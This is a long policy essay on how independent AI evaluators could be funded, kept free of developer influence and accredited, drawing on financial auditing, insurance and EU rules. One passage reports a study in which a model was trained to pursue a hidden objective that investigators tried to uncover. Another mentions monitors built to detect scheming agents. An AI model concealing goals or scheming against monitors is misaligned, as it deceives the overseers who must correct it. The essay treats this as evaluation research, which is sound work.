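Congress responded to the Enron scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit, investigates failures and sets fines. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US financial regulator also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

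Supporters of IVOs expect competition between licensed verifiers to give them a reason to invent better tests, which Fathom calls "a race to the top". Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports on a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026, with Hadfield as the opening speaker. The paper argues that governments lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone, that traditional rules tend to check procedures instead of results, and that companies left to regulate themselves do not consistently put the public first. Hadfield and Clark also want verifiers to be able to penalise developers, a power that Scholl says Fathom's version lacks.

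Both sides expect verifiers to compete but disagree about what they will compete on, which depends on what developers want from them. Fathom concedes that industry demand for independent checks is still weak, which supports Scholl's case. If developers mainly want legal protection, they have little reason to pay for a stricter verifier, because any licensed one can provide it. Verifiers would compete to test more rigorously only if customers or the licensing authority could recognise better testing.

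Scholl considers random assignment, a remedy discussed for credit raters, but objects that it destroys the competition meant to drive innovation. This objection seems too strong. Gujarat's auditors could not compete for customers, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. An AI scheme could similarly give more work to verifiers that performed well in re-checks.

The licensing authority would still need a way to measure verifiers' performance. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic similarly trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, did not. The licensing authority could set such tests for verifiers,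 although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

### When a public body should do the checking

Governments could also do some of the checking themselves. Stein and colleagues would decide this in three steps, starting with how critical the audit is. They judge this by features that were associated with government involvement in the regimes they compared, such as harm to third parties and sensitive evidence. If an audit scores high on these, they want a public body, or an auditor it appoints, to run it. They would let the company pick its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

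The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits to do. The third is to match auditors to each stage of the work, because different organisations can design a test, collect the evidence and judge it. At American nuclear plants, for example, the operator's staff help collect evidence on cybersecurity, but public bodies judge it.

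For AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that try to make a model do something dangerous and that need access to its inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. There are few leading developers, so a public body could plausibly keep up with the critical audits, but Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

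Under this division, a government laboratory might test whether the model behind the hospital's note-taking tool could help someone make a biological weapon, while a private firm might test how well the tool handles drug doses. That seems sensible, partly because a private evaluator may not be allowed to see the classified information that a weapons test can require.

A public body is still subject to government influence. When the NSA proposed a suspicious random number generator, NIST kept it in its standard for years. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed, or its military may depend on their models. Public funding removes the developer's influence over the fee, but the evaluator still needs protection from ministers and agencies that want a particular answer.

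### Donors, credits and friends

Donor money also removes the fee, but developers still offer METR and AVERI free use of their models. Free credits are a form of payment, since an evaluator would otherwise have to buy them. A donor can replace them fairly easily by paying for tokens at the list price. But no donor can buy early checkpoints, or a version of a closed model with its safeguards off, if the developer refuses to provide them. An evaluator that turns down both cash and credits can still lose most of its ability to work by upsetting one company.

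Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about science and technology, also objects to the donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. With a few exceptions, he places them in one network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds AI safety work.

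Two major donors to AI safety work have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. It is harder to tell how this overlap between investors and donors affects any one evaluator. Bak-Coleman drew his map of the network with a lot of help from AI and asks readers to report errors. The links on the map also don't show how much money was given or whether it came with conditions. He compares the evaluators with a smoking foundation funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, but METR refuses payment from the companies it tests.

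It is also unclear which way these ties would bias a report. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring findings about its models, while one who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings. An evaluator with both kinds of donor could feel pressure in both directions. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that the public has to believe that an evaluator is independent for its oversight to count.

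METR's conflict policy, which he quotes, sets a similar test. METR asks staff to write down their conflicts in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. But METR is then judging itself. It could publish the conflicts alongside each report and let readers decide. Donors from outside the network would also help, as would an occasional re-check by an organisation with different funders, since shared friendships would be less likely to influence both results.

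The forum's open letter on embedded evaluators asks frontier AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". The terms reported in September deal mainly with money and control, so METR could meet all of them and still lose its desks at Anthropic after a harsh report. In the Gujarat experiment, a factory could not dismiss the auditor it had drawn, a protection that these terms lack. A fixed period of access that the developer could not cut short would give METR similar protection.

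## Ways to share the cost

An evaluator needs income that the developer cannot cut off, even if the developer has no power to dismiss the evaluator. Many payers could share the cost of evaluation through membership dues, a voluntary fund, a levy, taxes, insurance premiums or conditional pledges. These arrangements differ mainly in who spends the money and what a payer can do when it dislikes a finding.

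### The boiler owners' association

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), a qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a German abbreviation for "technical inspection association". TÜV organisations now check products ranging from cars to medical devices.

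The boiler owners paid the association, which sent the inspectors. The association also insured the boilers, so an explosion at one member's works cost the others money, and each member had a reason to want strict inspections of everyone else. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar incentive for AI. If AI companies had to bear part of the cost of each other's catastrophic failures, they might monitor one another and set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

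The boiler owners had an easier problem than AI developers do. A bad boiler threatened its owner's workers and premises, and an inspector could recognise a cracked plate. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on outsiders, and a club of five or six developers could quietly agree on a lenient inspection. The most careless developer could also refuse to join. German states gave boiler owners a practical reason to join their associations by accepting the associations' inspections in place of state inspections.

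The TÜV organisations have also changed since then, and now sell many of their inspections to the companies they inspect. In 2018 TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary certified a mining company's dam at Brumadinho as stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. An association that starts out serving all its members can end up with the same conflict of interest as any other paid auditor.

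### A voluntary fund

AI developers already have a small pooled fund, in which an intermediary collects money from several payers and passes it on. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and in late 2023 they and several donors set up the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. METR's donors pledged about that much per month, on average, in its best six months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, which reviewers chose from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio received one to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm.

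These grants pay for research, not for checking a particular model before its release. Better test methods help every evaluator, but a hospital would still need someone to apply them to the model behind its note-taking tool.

The fund also lost its independent manager, the nonprofit Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Forum then took over. This matters even if nobody planned it, because the developers' own industry body now manages money that partly supports the developers' evaluators.

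A month later Koivula and Tlaie proposed a larger AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators itself. The Forum would provide the first money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set entry requirements for evaluators, move them to a different developer after a fixed period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Each developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

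Koivula and Tlaie took $19 billion and $100 billion as the low and high ends of such spending by top companies in 2025. At a rate of 0.05%, a company would owe $9.5 million at the low end and $50 million at the high end. They note that these amounts are close to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

Spending has grown a lot since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and 0.05 per cent of that is about $362 million. The four would owe less than this, because some of the money goes on warehouses, ordinary cloud services and other things that have little to do with general-purpose AI. Even if only a fifth of the spending counted, the fund would receive about $72 million a year from these four companies alone.

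Koivula and Tlaie see the fund's growth with the industry as an advantage, but it could grow too fast for the money to be spent well. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. If AI's share of that spending had stayed constant, their contributions would have risen by 77 per cent in a year, and a few dozen verification bodies could hardly have hired that fast. A slump in construction would cut the fund just as sharply, even though the models already in use would still need checking.

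The larger weakness is that developers could decline to pay. Every developer would like the others to fund the evaluators, and any of them could leave after a critical report. If four developers paid equal shares, losing one would cut the evaluators' income by a quarter.

### What the contribution should depend on

Fees based on capital spending can also miss developers that rent their computers, because rent is usually a running cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers train equally powerful models. The first builds a data centre for $20 billion and owes the fund $10 million. The second rents the same computing power for $4 billion a year and may owe nothing. This is a serious gap, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rent much of their computing power.

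The fund could charge the company that owns the rented data centre, but that company did not train the model and may argue that it only provides cloud services. Charging both the owner and the company that trained the model would count the same computers twice.

Three other bases would catch a developer that rents.

| Basis | What it misses | How easily outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Rented computing | Listed companies publish the total but not the share for AI development |
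| AI revenue | Developers that have little to sell yet, or give their models away | Fairly easily for a company that sells only AI, but not for one that adds AI to its search engine or office software |
| Research and development spending | Developers that copy others' work cheaply | Auditors check the total, but companies have some choice over what to include |
| Training compute | Efficient developers, and improvements made after training | Only with the developer's or the cloud company's records |

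Charging developers by revenue comes closest to charging those who benefit, because revenue roughly tracks how much people use a model. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is a better indicator of how dangerous the model could be. Trout (2024) would base a mandatory insurance fee for each large training run on its compute. He recommends "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods so that a developer doesn't pay less because it needs fewer calculations to reach the same ability. Someone would have to estimate that adjustment, and the developers would dispute it.

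A levy could combine the bases. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic suggests this test for deciding which developers to regulate, but a levy could use it too. The spending threshold would still cover a developer that rents its computers, and the revenue threshold would cover one with a mature product. Anthropic also expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and the compute threshold would then miss some risky developers.

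### A levy on listed companies

A levy is a compulsory contribution that the law sets by formula, so a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a report. A levy provides most of the funding for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors. The PCAOB first sets a budget and then divides the bill, whereas the Assessment Fund would fix the rate and spend whatever came in. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million. According to the SEC (2026), the US financial regulator, the levy provides $306.0 million, of which $280.3 million comes from listed companies and investment funds and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers.

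The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the formula for companies:

company's fee = total fee for all companies × (company's market value ÷ sum of all companies' market values)

Market value means the average monthly value of a company's shares over the previous calendar year. A company that makes up 1 per cent of the combined market value pays about $2.8 million. If every company's value doubles, nobody's share of the cost changes. Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and only a tenth of their value counts. Under the U.S. Code, brokers and dealers pay in proportion to their net capital instead.

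Small companies pay very little towards the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In an early round of fees, the PCAOB notified more than 8,500 companies of what they owed, and the largest 1,000 owed 87 per cent of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes Oxley hit*. Just under two-thirds of all the companies notified owed $1,000 or less.

The PCAOB rarely has to chase companies for payment, mainly because listed companies need a clean audit opinion and an auditor may not normally sign one while a company's fee is overdue. Fees are due 30 days after the invoice, and late payers also owe 6 per cent annual interest. An AI levy could work the same way if developers needed a verification body's certificate and the body had to refuse it to any developer with an overdue fee.

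The PCAOB spends its levy on supervising auditors, not on the audits themselves. A similar levy for AI would therefore fund a body that supervises evaluators, without changing who pays the evaluators. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) reports that some consultation respondents suggested similar boards, which would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. To make evaluators financially independent of developers, a levy would also have to pay for the evaluations.

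A levy protects a body from pressure by individual payers, but the government can still control its budget. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows that the SEC oversees the PCAOB's budget from early guidance to final approval. For 2026 the budget fell by 9.4 per cent and the levy by 18.4 per cent. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that the fee "functions as a tax" and called for restraint. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reported that staff numbers would fall from 864 to 817. Automatic federal spending cuts also apply to the PCAOB, even though companies and brokers provide most of its income, so it had to hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget.

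### When a few companies provide most of the money

Some developers have said they would support shared funding. In its framework, Anthropic asks governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators can stay "financially independent of any given developer". It also lists "pooled funding through a common industry fund" among possible safeguards. However, Anthropic supports pooled funding only as an option and names no amount or administrator. Three months later, it announced that it would pay Accenture directly.

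In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the government's own testing centre more money. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes all three developers as converging on independent verification, but they have not agreed on who should pay for it.

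Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry that AI companies would steer a body they fund. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, but even public governors can develop conflicts of interest that draw the board away from the public's priorities. They therefore want to separate the money by purpose. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, but none of their money would go into defining what counts as safe. Research institutes and nonprofits that serve the public would run the evaluations. Companies would also commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

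The last idea would secure access, which donations cannot do. Keeping the funding separate is harder. Whoever builds the testing tools has some say over what evaluators can measure, and someone else must still pay for the evaluations and for defining safety. The PCAOB has thousands of payers, while an AI fund would have perhaps ten, and one of them might pay a third of the total. A levy would stop that company from leaving the fund, but the company could still lobby for a smaller budget.

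A voluntary fund might also break competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Developers that meet to run a fund could discuss release dates or prices, or agree to hold down what they pay evaluators. The fund would also be the largest customer of many evaluators, so an evaluator left off its approved list might not survive. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent administrator partly because of these competition concerns. Developers would then have little reason to meet, but the administrator would still decide which evaluators got work. Under a levy, the law sets contributions, so rivals don't have to agree on them.

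Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but the sums are small. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue contributed $10 million and recovered all of it through higher prices, its prices would rise by 0.05 per cent. A software vendor that spends $100,000 a year on the model would pay $50 more, compared with $5,000 for each user in the earlier example. Passing the cost on also deals with free riding among customers, because nobody can use the model without contributing. It works less well if some developers escape the charge, since those that pay would lose business if they raised their prices.

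### Government institutes

Taxes are the only one of these channels that can easily charge people who benefit from safer AI without using it. Britain and the United States both fund institutes that test AI models with public money, on very different scales. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year after that, until 2029/30. The plan gives the institute unusually long notice of its income, but inflation will reduce what £60 million can buy, and a later government can change the figure.

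The American centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its British counterpart has nearly eight times as much, at about $1.30 to the pound. A bill to establish the American centre in law would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the exact cost.

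The difference may already affect results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their newest models and the American centre with finding none. Staffing probably matters as much as money, since the British institute had more than three times as many people. The credits developers give in their own documents are also an imperfect measure of either body's work.

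The American centre has also lost much of its independence this year. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. Later that month, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt.

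The halt may not have covered everything. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026) describes a narrower complaint from August, that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. But by November it had stopped publishing research altogether, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

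Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Some findings need to stay secret, such as instructions for an attack that still works. But a hospital learns nothing from an assessment the government keeps secret, though it still benefits if the developer repairs the flaw. A law could protect a public institute in ways that a larger budget alone would not, by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish at least a summary of each assessment.

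### Insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay hosted by the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues instead for requiring developers to insure themselves against liability for harm. The insurer would assess the developer's risk before setting a premium, and could hire evaluators to help. A lenient insurer charges too little and then has to pay claims from its own capital, whereas an evaluator that the developer pays may profit from being lenient.

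Insurers also have a reason to pay for work that helps many people. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours too. The owner has little reason to pay for their protection, but a company that insures most of the street does. In the earlier example, a single user captured one four-hundredth of an evaluation's value to the group. An insurer that covered 60 per cent of the group's losses would capture much more, if most of the value came from preventing losses it had insured.

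Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law holds them responsible. For example, if a court cannot trace a patient's injury to an AI model, the developer's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to look for the flaw.

Insurers also struggle to price the risk. They can't see which models a customer runs, how it governs them, or whether the safety controls it describes exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. An insurer can also limit its payouts instead of spending money to reduce the risk. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports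 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

The largest losses are the hardest to insure because a flaw in one model can affect every user at once. Suppose an insurer covers 400 users, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million, so it expects to pay $4 million a year. If the losses are independent, as house fires in different towns roughly are, the chance of more than ten claims in a year is about 0.3 per cent, and $10 million would nearly always be enough. If all the losses come from the same flaw, the expected cost is still $4 million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 400 users claim at once and the insurer owes $400 million. To cover that, it must hold 40 times as much capital for the same average loss, and premiums must be higher to pay for holding it.

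Investors could supply some of the capital by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that a separate company would hold the investors' money as collateral while the developer paid them a regular return, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the collateral would help cover the losses. The bond would need a definition of catastrophe that nobody could dispute afterwards, but AI catastrophes have no standard measure comparable to an earthquake's magnitude.

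Trout accepts that private insurers cannot cover the most extreme risks and wants a government agency to take them on. The fee on each training run would pay for this, and he would also use the scheme to support safety research. This fee would be much closer to a levy than to ordinary insurance. Private insurance seems better suited to frequent, traceable harms, such as mistakes by the hospital's note-taking tool. It could pay for a good deal of testing for those harms, although an insurer may prefer to keep the results from its competitors.

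### Conditional pledges by users

Downstream users could also raise the money themselves. In the example with 400 users, the main obstacle was that a contributor might lose $5,000 if too few others paid. An assurance contract removes that risk because each user promises to pay only if total pledges reach a target. Some crowdfunding websites work this way.

A user can still hold back its pledge and hope that the others reach the target. If enough users do this, the evaluation doesn't happen. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy in his 1998 paper *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*. The organiser promises that if the target is missed, everyone who pledged will get a small bonus.

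Suppose the evaluation costs $2 million, its results are worth $20,000 to each of the 400 users, and the organiser needs 200 of them to pledge $10,000 each. If fewer than 200 pledge, each user who pledged receives $100.

| Other users who pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 199 | $100 | $0 |
| Exactly 199 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 200 or more | $10,000 | $20,000 |

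Without the bonus, the top row would show $0 for both choices, and everyone might stay out. With it, pledges would not stay stuck at, say, 150, because any other user gains by joining until the total reaches 200. After that, the remaining users do better by staying out, so half of all users pay and the other half use the results for free.

If the target is all 400 users at $5,000 each, pledging is the best choice whatever the others do, because the evaluation cannot go ahead unless everyone pledges. But one hospital that overlooks the email would then stop the project, so a lower target is more likely to work, though it is less fair.

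The organiser risks up to 199 × $100, or $19,900, in bonuses. It could charge each user $10,100 instead of $10,000 and earn $20,000 if the contract succeeds, so a company could run such contracts for profit. It would have to judge demand well, because if most users think the results are worth less than the price, some may pledge only to collect the bonus, expecting the target to be missed.

Users could also pledge to pay only if the developer gave the evaluator a fixed period of access and let it publish. A developer might listen to 200 customers who asked for this together. However, pledges would reflect only what the results are worth to the users who make them, so taxpayers, donors or developers would still have to pay for testing that mainly protects outsiders.

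## How verification bodies would be accredited

Someone has to decide which evaluators should receive the money, whether it comes from a levy or from 400 pledges. A hospital could read evaluators' past reports, but judging those takes much the same expertise as running the tests. Under accreditation, specialists would assess the evaluators, and any buyer could use their decisions.

### Who checks the checkers

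Most countries already accredit the laboratories that test ordinary products. A laboratory that measures the lead in paint, for example, follows a published standard, and a national accreditor sends experts to check whether it can apply that standard properly. No higher body oversees the accreditors, and accreditors from different countries review one another. These reviews allow a toy shop in Spain to accept a test report from Japan.

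EU law limits each accreditation to "a specific conformity assessment activity", as *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* explains (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, all four of whom work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditor). Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in paint, for example, can't use that accreditation as proof that it measures noise well.

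ISO and IEC publish the requirements for each level of the system.

| Document | Who must follow it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Stay impartial, offer no services that compete with the bodies they accredit, use competent assessors, keep checking after the first decision |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Show that test methods work, estimate the uncertainty of results, compare results with other laboratories |
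| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Employ inspectors who can exercise professional judgement, and be independent of what they inspect or limit the conflict |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Have someone outside the evaluation make the decision, control the use of the mark |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Send competent auditors every year, keep auditing apart from consultancy |
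| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Follow 17021-1, plus further rules on auditors' knowledge of AI and the length of audits |

Counting the drug doses that a note-taking tool omits is testing. A search for hidden deception is probably closer to inspection, because it depends heavily on the inspector's judgement about where to look. A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from a management system certifier. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone doesn't establish that a certifier is competent to assess a technical system. A hospital that sees the word "accredited" on a certificate should therefore check what the accreditation covers.

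### From application to withdrawal

A new ten-person company that tests medical note-taking tools and wants accreditation as a laboratory would first propose a scope, such as tests for omitted drug doses in English-language notes. It would then send the accreditor its procedures, its staff's qualifications and evidence that its method works, such as how often two of its testers agree on what counts as an omission.

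Assessors read these documents and then visit the company. At least one of them needs to understand language models well enough to question the technical staff. They pick a finished report and trace it back to the original recordings and scores. They also watch the company test a real customer's tool, because the manual alone doesn't show that staff follow it. The company then gets a list of shortcomings and a deadline for correcting them. Someone who took no part in the assessment decides whether to grant accreditation, and the accreditor publishes the scope of any accreditation granted.

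ISO/IEC 17011 requires a full reassessment at least every five years and normally requires assessors to return at least every two years, though many accreditors visit every year. If a verification body loses the only tester who understands a method, the accreditor can suspend the body's accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

Accreditors typically charge an application fee, a daily rate for assessors and an annual fee. In an example with invented prices, the application costs £1,500, the first assessment takes 13 assessor-days at £1,200 each, and one employee spends half a year preparing, at a cost of £50,000. The fees come to £17,100, and preparation may well cost a real applicant more than the fees too. The total of about £67,000 is 4.5 per cent of a £1.5 million annual budget, but 0.2 per cent of the budget of a testing firm with £30 million a year.

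Accreditation assessors would find it harder to observe a body like Apollo, which works inside a developer under confidentiality terms. They would need the developer's consent to observe the work and perhaps to read the findings. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes that professional associations consider including a right of access to client information in their membership agreements. Developers would then have to accept the same term in their contracts with evaluators. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat an evaluator's work product as confidential, so they would probably need an exception for this access.

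### One national accreditor or several

Applicants pay their accreditor, so the conflict of interest between developers and evaluators can reappear between evaluators and accreditors. An accreditor that might lose customers to a rival has a reason to be lenient. The EU deals with this by allowing only one accreditor per member state. Jacobs and colleagues describe this national accreditor as a non-profit public authority, and a laboratory must normally apply to the one in its own country.

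American laboratories can usually choose among several accreditors, including ANAB, A2LA and the International Accreditation Service, and compare their prices and waiting times. The government also accredits some laboratories itself, including those that test cryptographic modules. Competition helps an applicant whose accreditor is slow or knows little about its field, whereas a European applicant in that position has few other options. But there are only a few dozen AI evaluators in the world, and assessing them would hardly keep a team of AI experts busy at each of several accreditors. A single accreditor per country, or one that several countries share for AI, seems a better use of scarce experts.

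The two international networks of accreditors have also merged. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered accreditors of laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered accreditors of certifiers. On 1 January 2026, both were replaced by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), whose members recognise one another's accreditations under a single agreement. Accreditations under the old networks remain valid during the transition. According to ENAC, Spain's accreditor, the first members include 156 accreditation bodies.

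Six regional groups continue to organise the peer reviews, in which accreditors check one another against ISO/IEC 17011. A review can expose an accreditor that takes on unqualified assessors or skips visits. It is less useful where the reviewers know no more about AI than the accreditor does. Reviewers may also be lenient because they will be reviewed in turn.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

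Some EU laws require a company to have its product checked by a "notified body". According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a member state verifies such a body, designates it to do these checks, and reports it to the Commission and the other member states. Accreditation is the preferred way for the body to prove its competence, but the state must still designate it.

Announcements can make accreditation sound like designation by a state. In March 2026 DEKRA, a German testing company, called itself the first officially authorised organisation to assess sensitive biometric systems under the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. The Dutch accreditor had accredited it, but by mid-October DEKRA had not announced that any state had designated it.

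The Act requires assessment by a notified body for only some high-risk systems. Developers of biometric systems need one only if they haven't fully applied harmonised standards, or if no such standards exist. Developers assess their own systems for hiring, education and most other high-risk uses on the Act's list. For AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products, whether a notified body is needed depends on the law for that product. The hospital's note-taking tool may not legally be a medical device, in which case a notified body might never assess it.

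Where the Act's own procedure for notified bodies applies, the body examines the developer's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and it keeps checking afterwards. The European association of accreditors recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for this work because the work involves more than a management audit. Jacobs and colleagues think both the management and technical assessments are necessary, because a single inspection of a system that keeps changing is inconclusive and an audit of procedures may never examine the system itself. They warned that a proposed amendment would let some regulated products skip the technical assessment. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires both, though manufacturers can still avoid a notified body where the law for their product allows it and they have applied harmonised standards.

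The supply of notified bodies is a bigger problem than the rules. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, points out that designation for AI cannot begin until the EU and the member states have adopted implementing rules, which may not happen until early 2027. The rules for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, so notified bodies would have well under two years to get designated and assess the devices. Team-NB's members would do this work and would benefit from an easier process, but the EU also acknowledges in the amending regulation that national arrangements for conformity assessment are late.

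As a stopgap, the amended Act lets existing notified bodies for regulated products assess the AI in those products, provided that earlier checks covered their independence and their staff's competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. BSI (2026) sees a problem with the competence condition, because the authorities tested medical device bodies on their knowledge of devices, not of AI risks. BSI has a commercial interest in the issue, but it is right that the authorities could not have tested these bodies against requirements that didn't yet exist.

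A buyer can check a body's claim that it has been designated, because *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out.

### BSI's three schemes

BSI is selling AI assessments without waiting for designation. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes the three that BSI launched on 14 October.

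The first follows the AI Act's procedure for high-risk biometric systems. It is a pilot, and until a state designates BSI, it can only help developers prepare for the formal assessment. The second tests finished applications of language models, including chatbots and summarisation tools, for qualities such as factual consistency and correct answers. The third assesses how a company manages the risks of one AI product, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an ISO/IEC guide to AI risk. Companies that pass this assessment receive a certificate and may display BSI's mark.

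The second scheme is the most useful to the hospital because BSI would test the note-taking tool with the vendor's own instructions and safeguards in place. BSI's customers get a report on the strengths and weaknesses it finds. A vendor could pass the third scheme by managing risk in an orderly way, even if its tool wrote mediocre notes. The mark comes with the third scheme, so hospitals may see it more often than the test results they need.

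### Certifying individual evaluators

An accredited organisation can lose its competence when two or three people resign, and AI developers recruit from the same small pool. Personal certificates would show which skills each person has, wherever they work. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 professionals and experts about this for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. The interviewees broadly agreed that an evaluator needs technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each.

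Groves and colleagues recommend modular certificates, since someone who examines AI in finance needs different skills from someone who examines social media. One interviewee also wanted separate levels for newcomers and experienced evaluators. With modules, the biologists at SecureBio could qualify in their own field without learning to attack computer networks.

Deciding who would issue the certificates is harder. BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors already train auditors, and many of the interviewees thought their own organisation best placed to certify people. Most wanted a government or national accreditor to back the scheme. Without a trusted backer, buyers cannot tell a demanding course from an easy one. Experienced evaluators may also not bother to apply, in which case a certificate could become a sign that its holder is new to the work.

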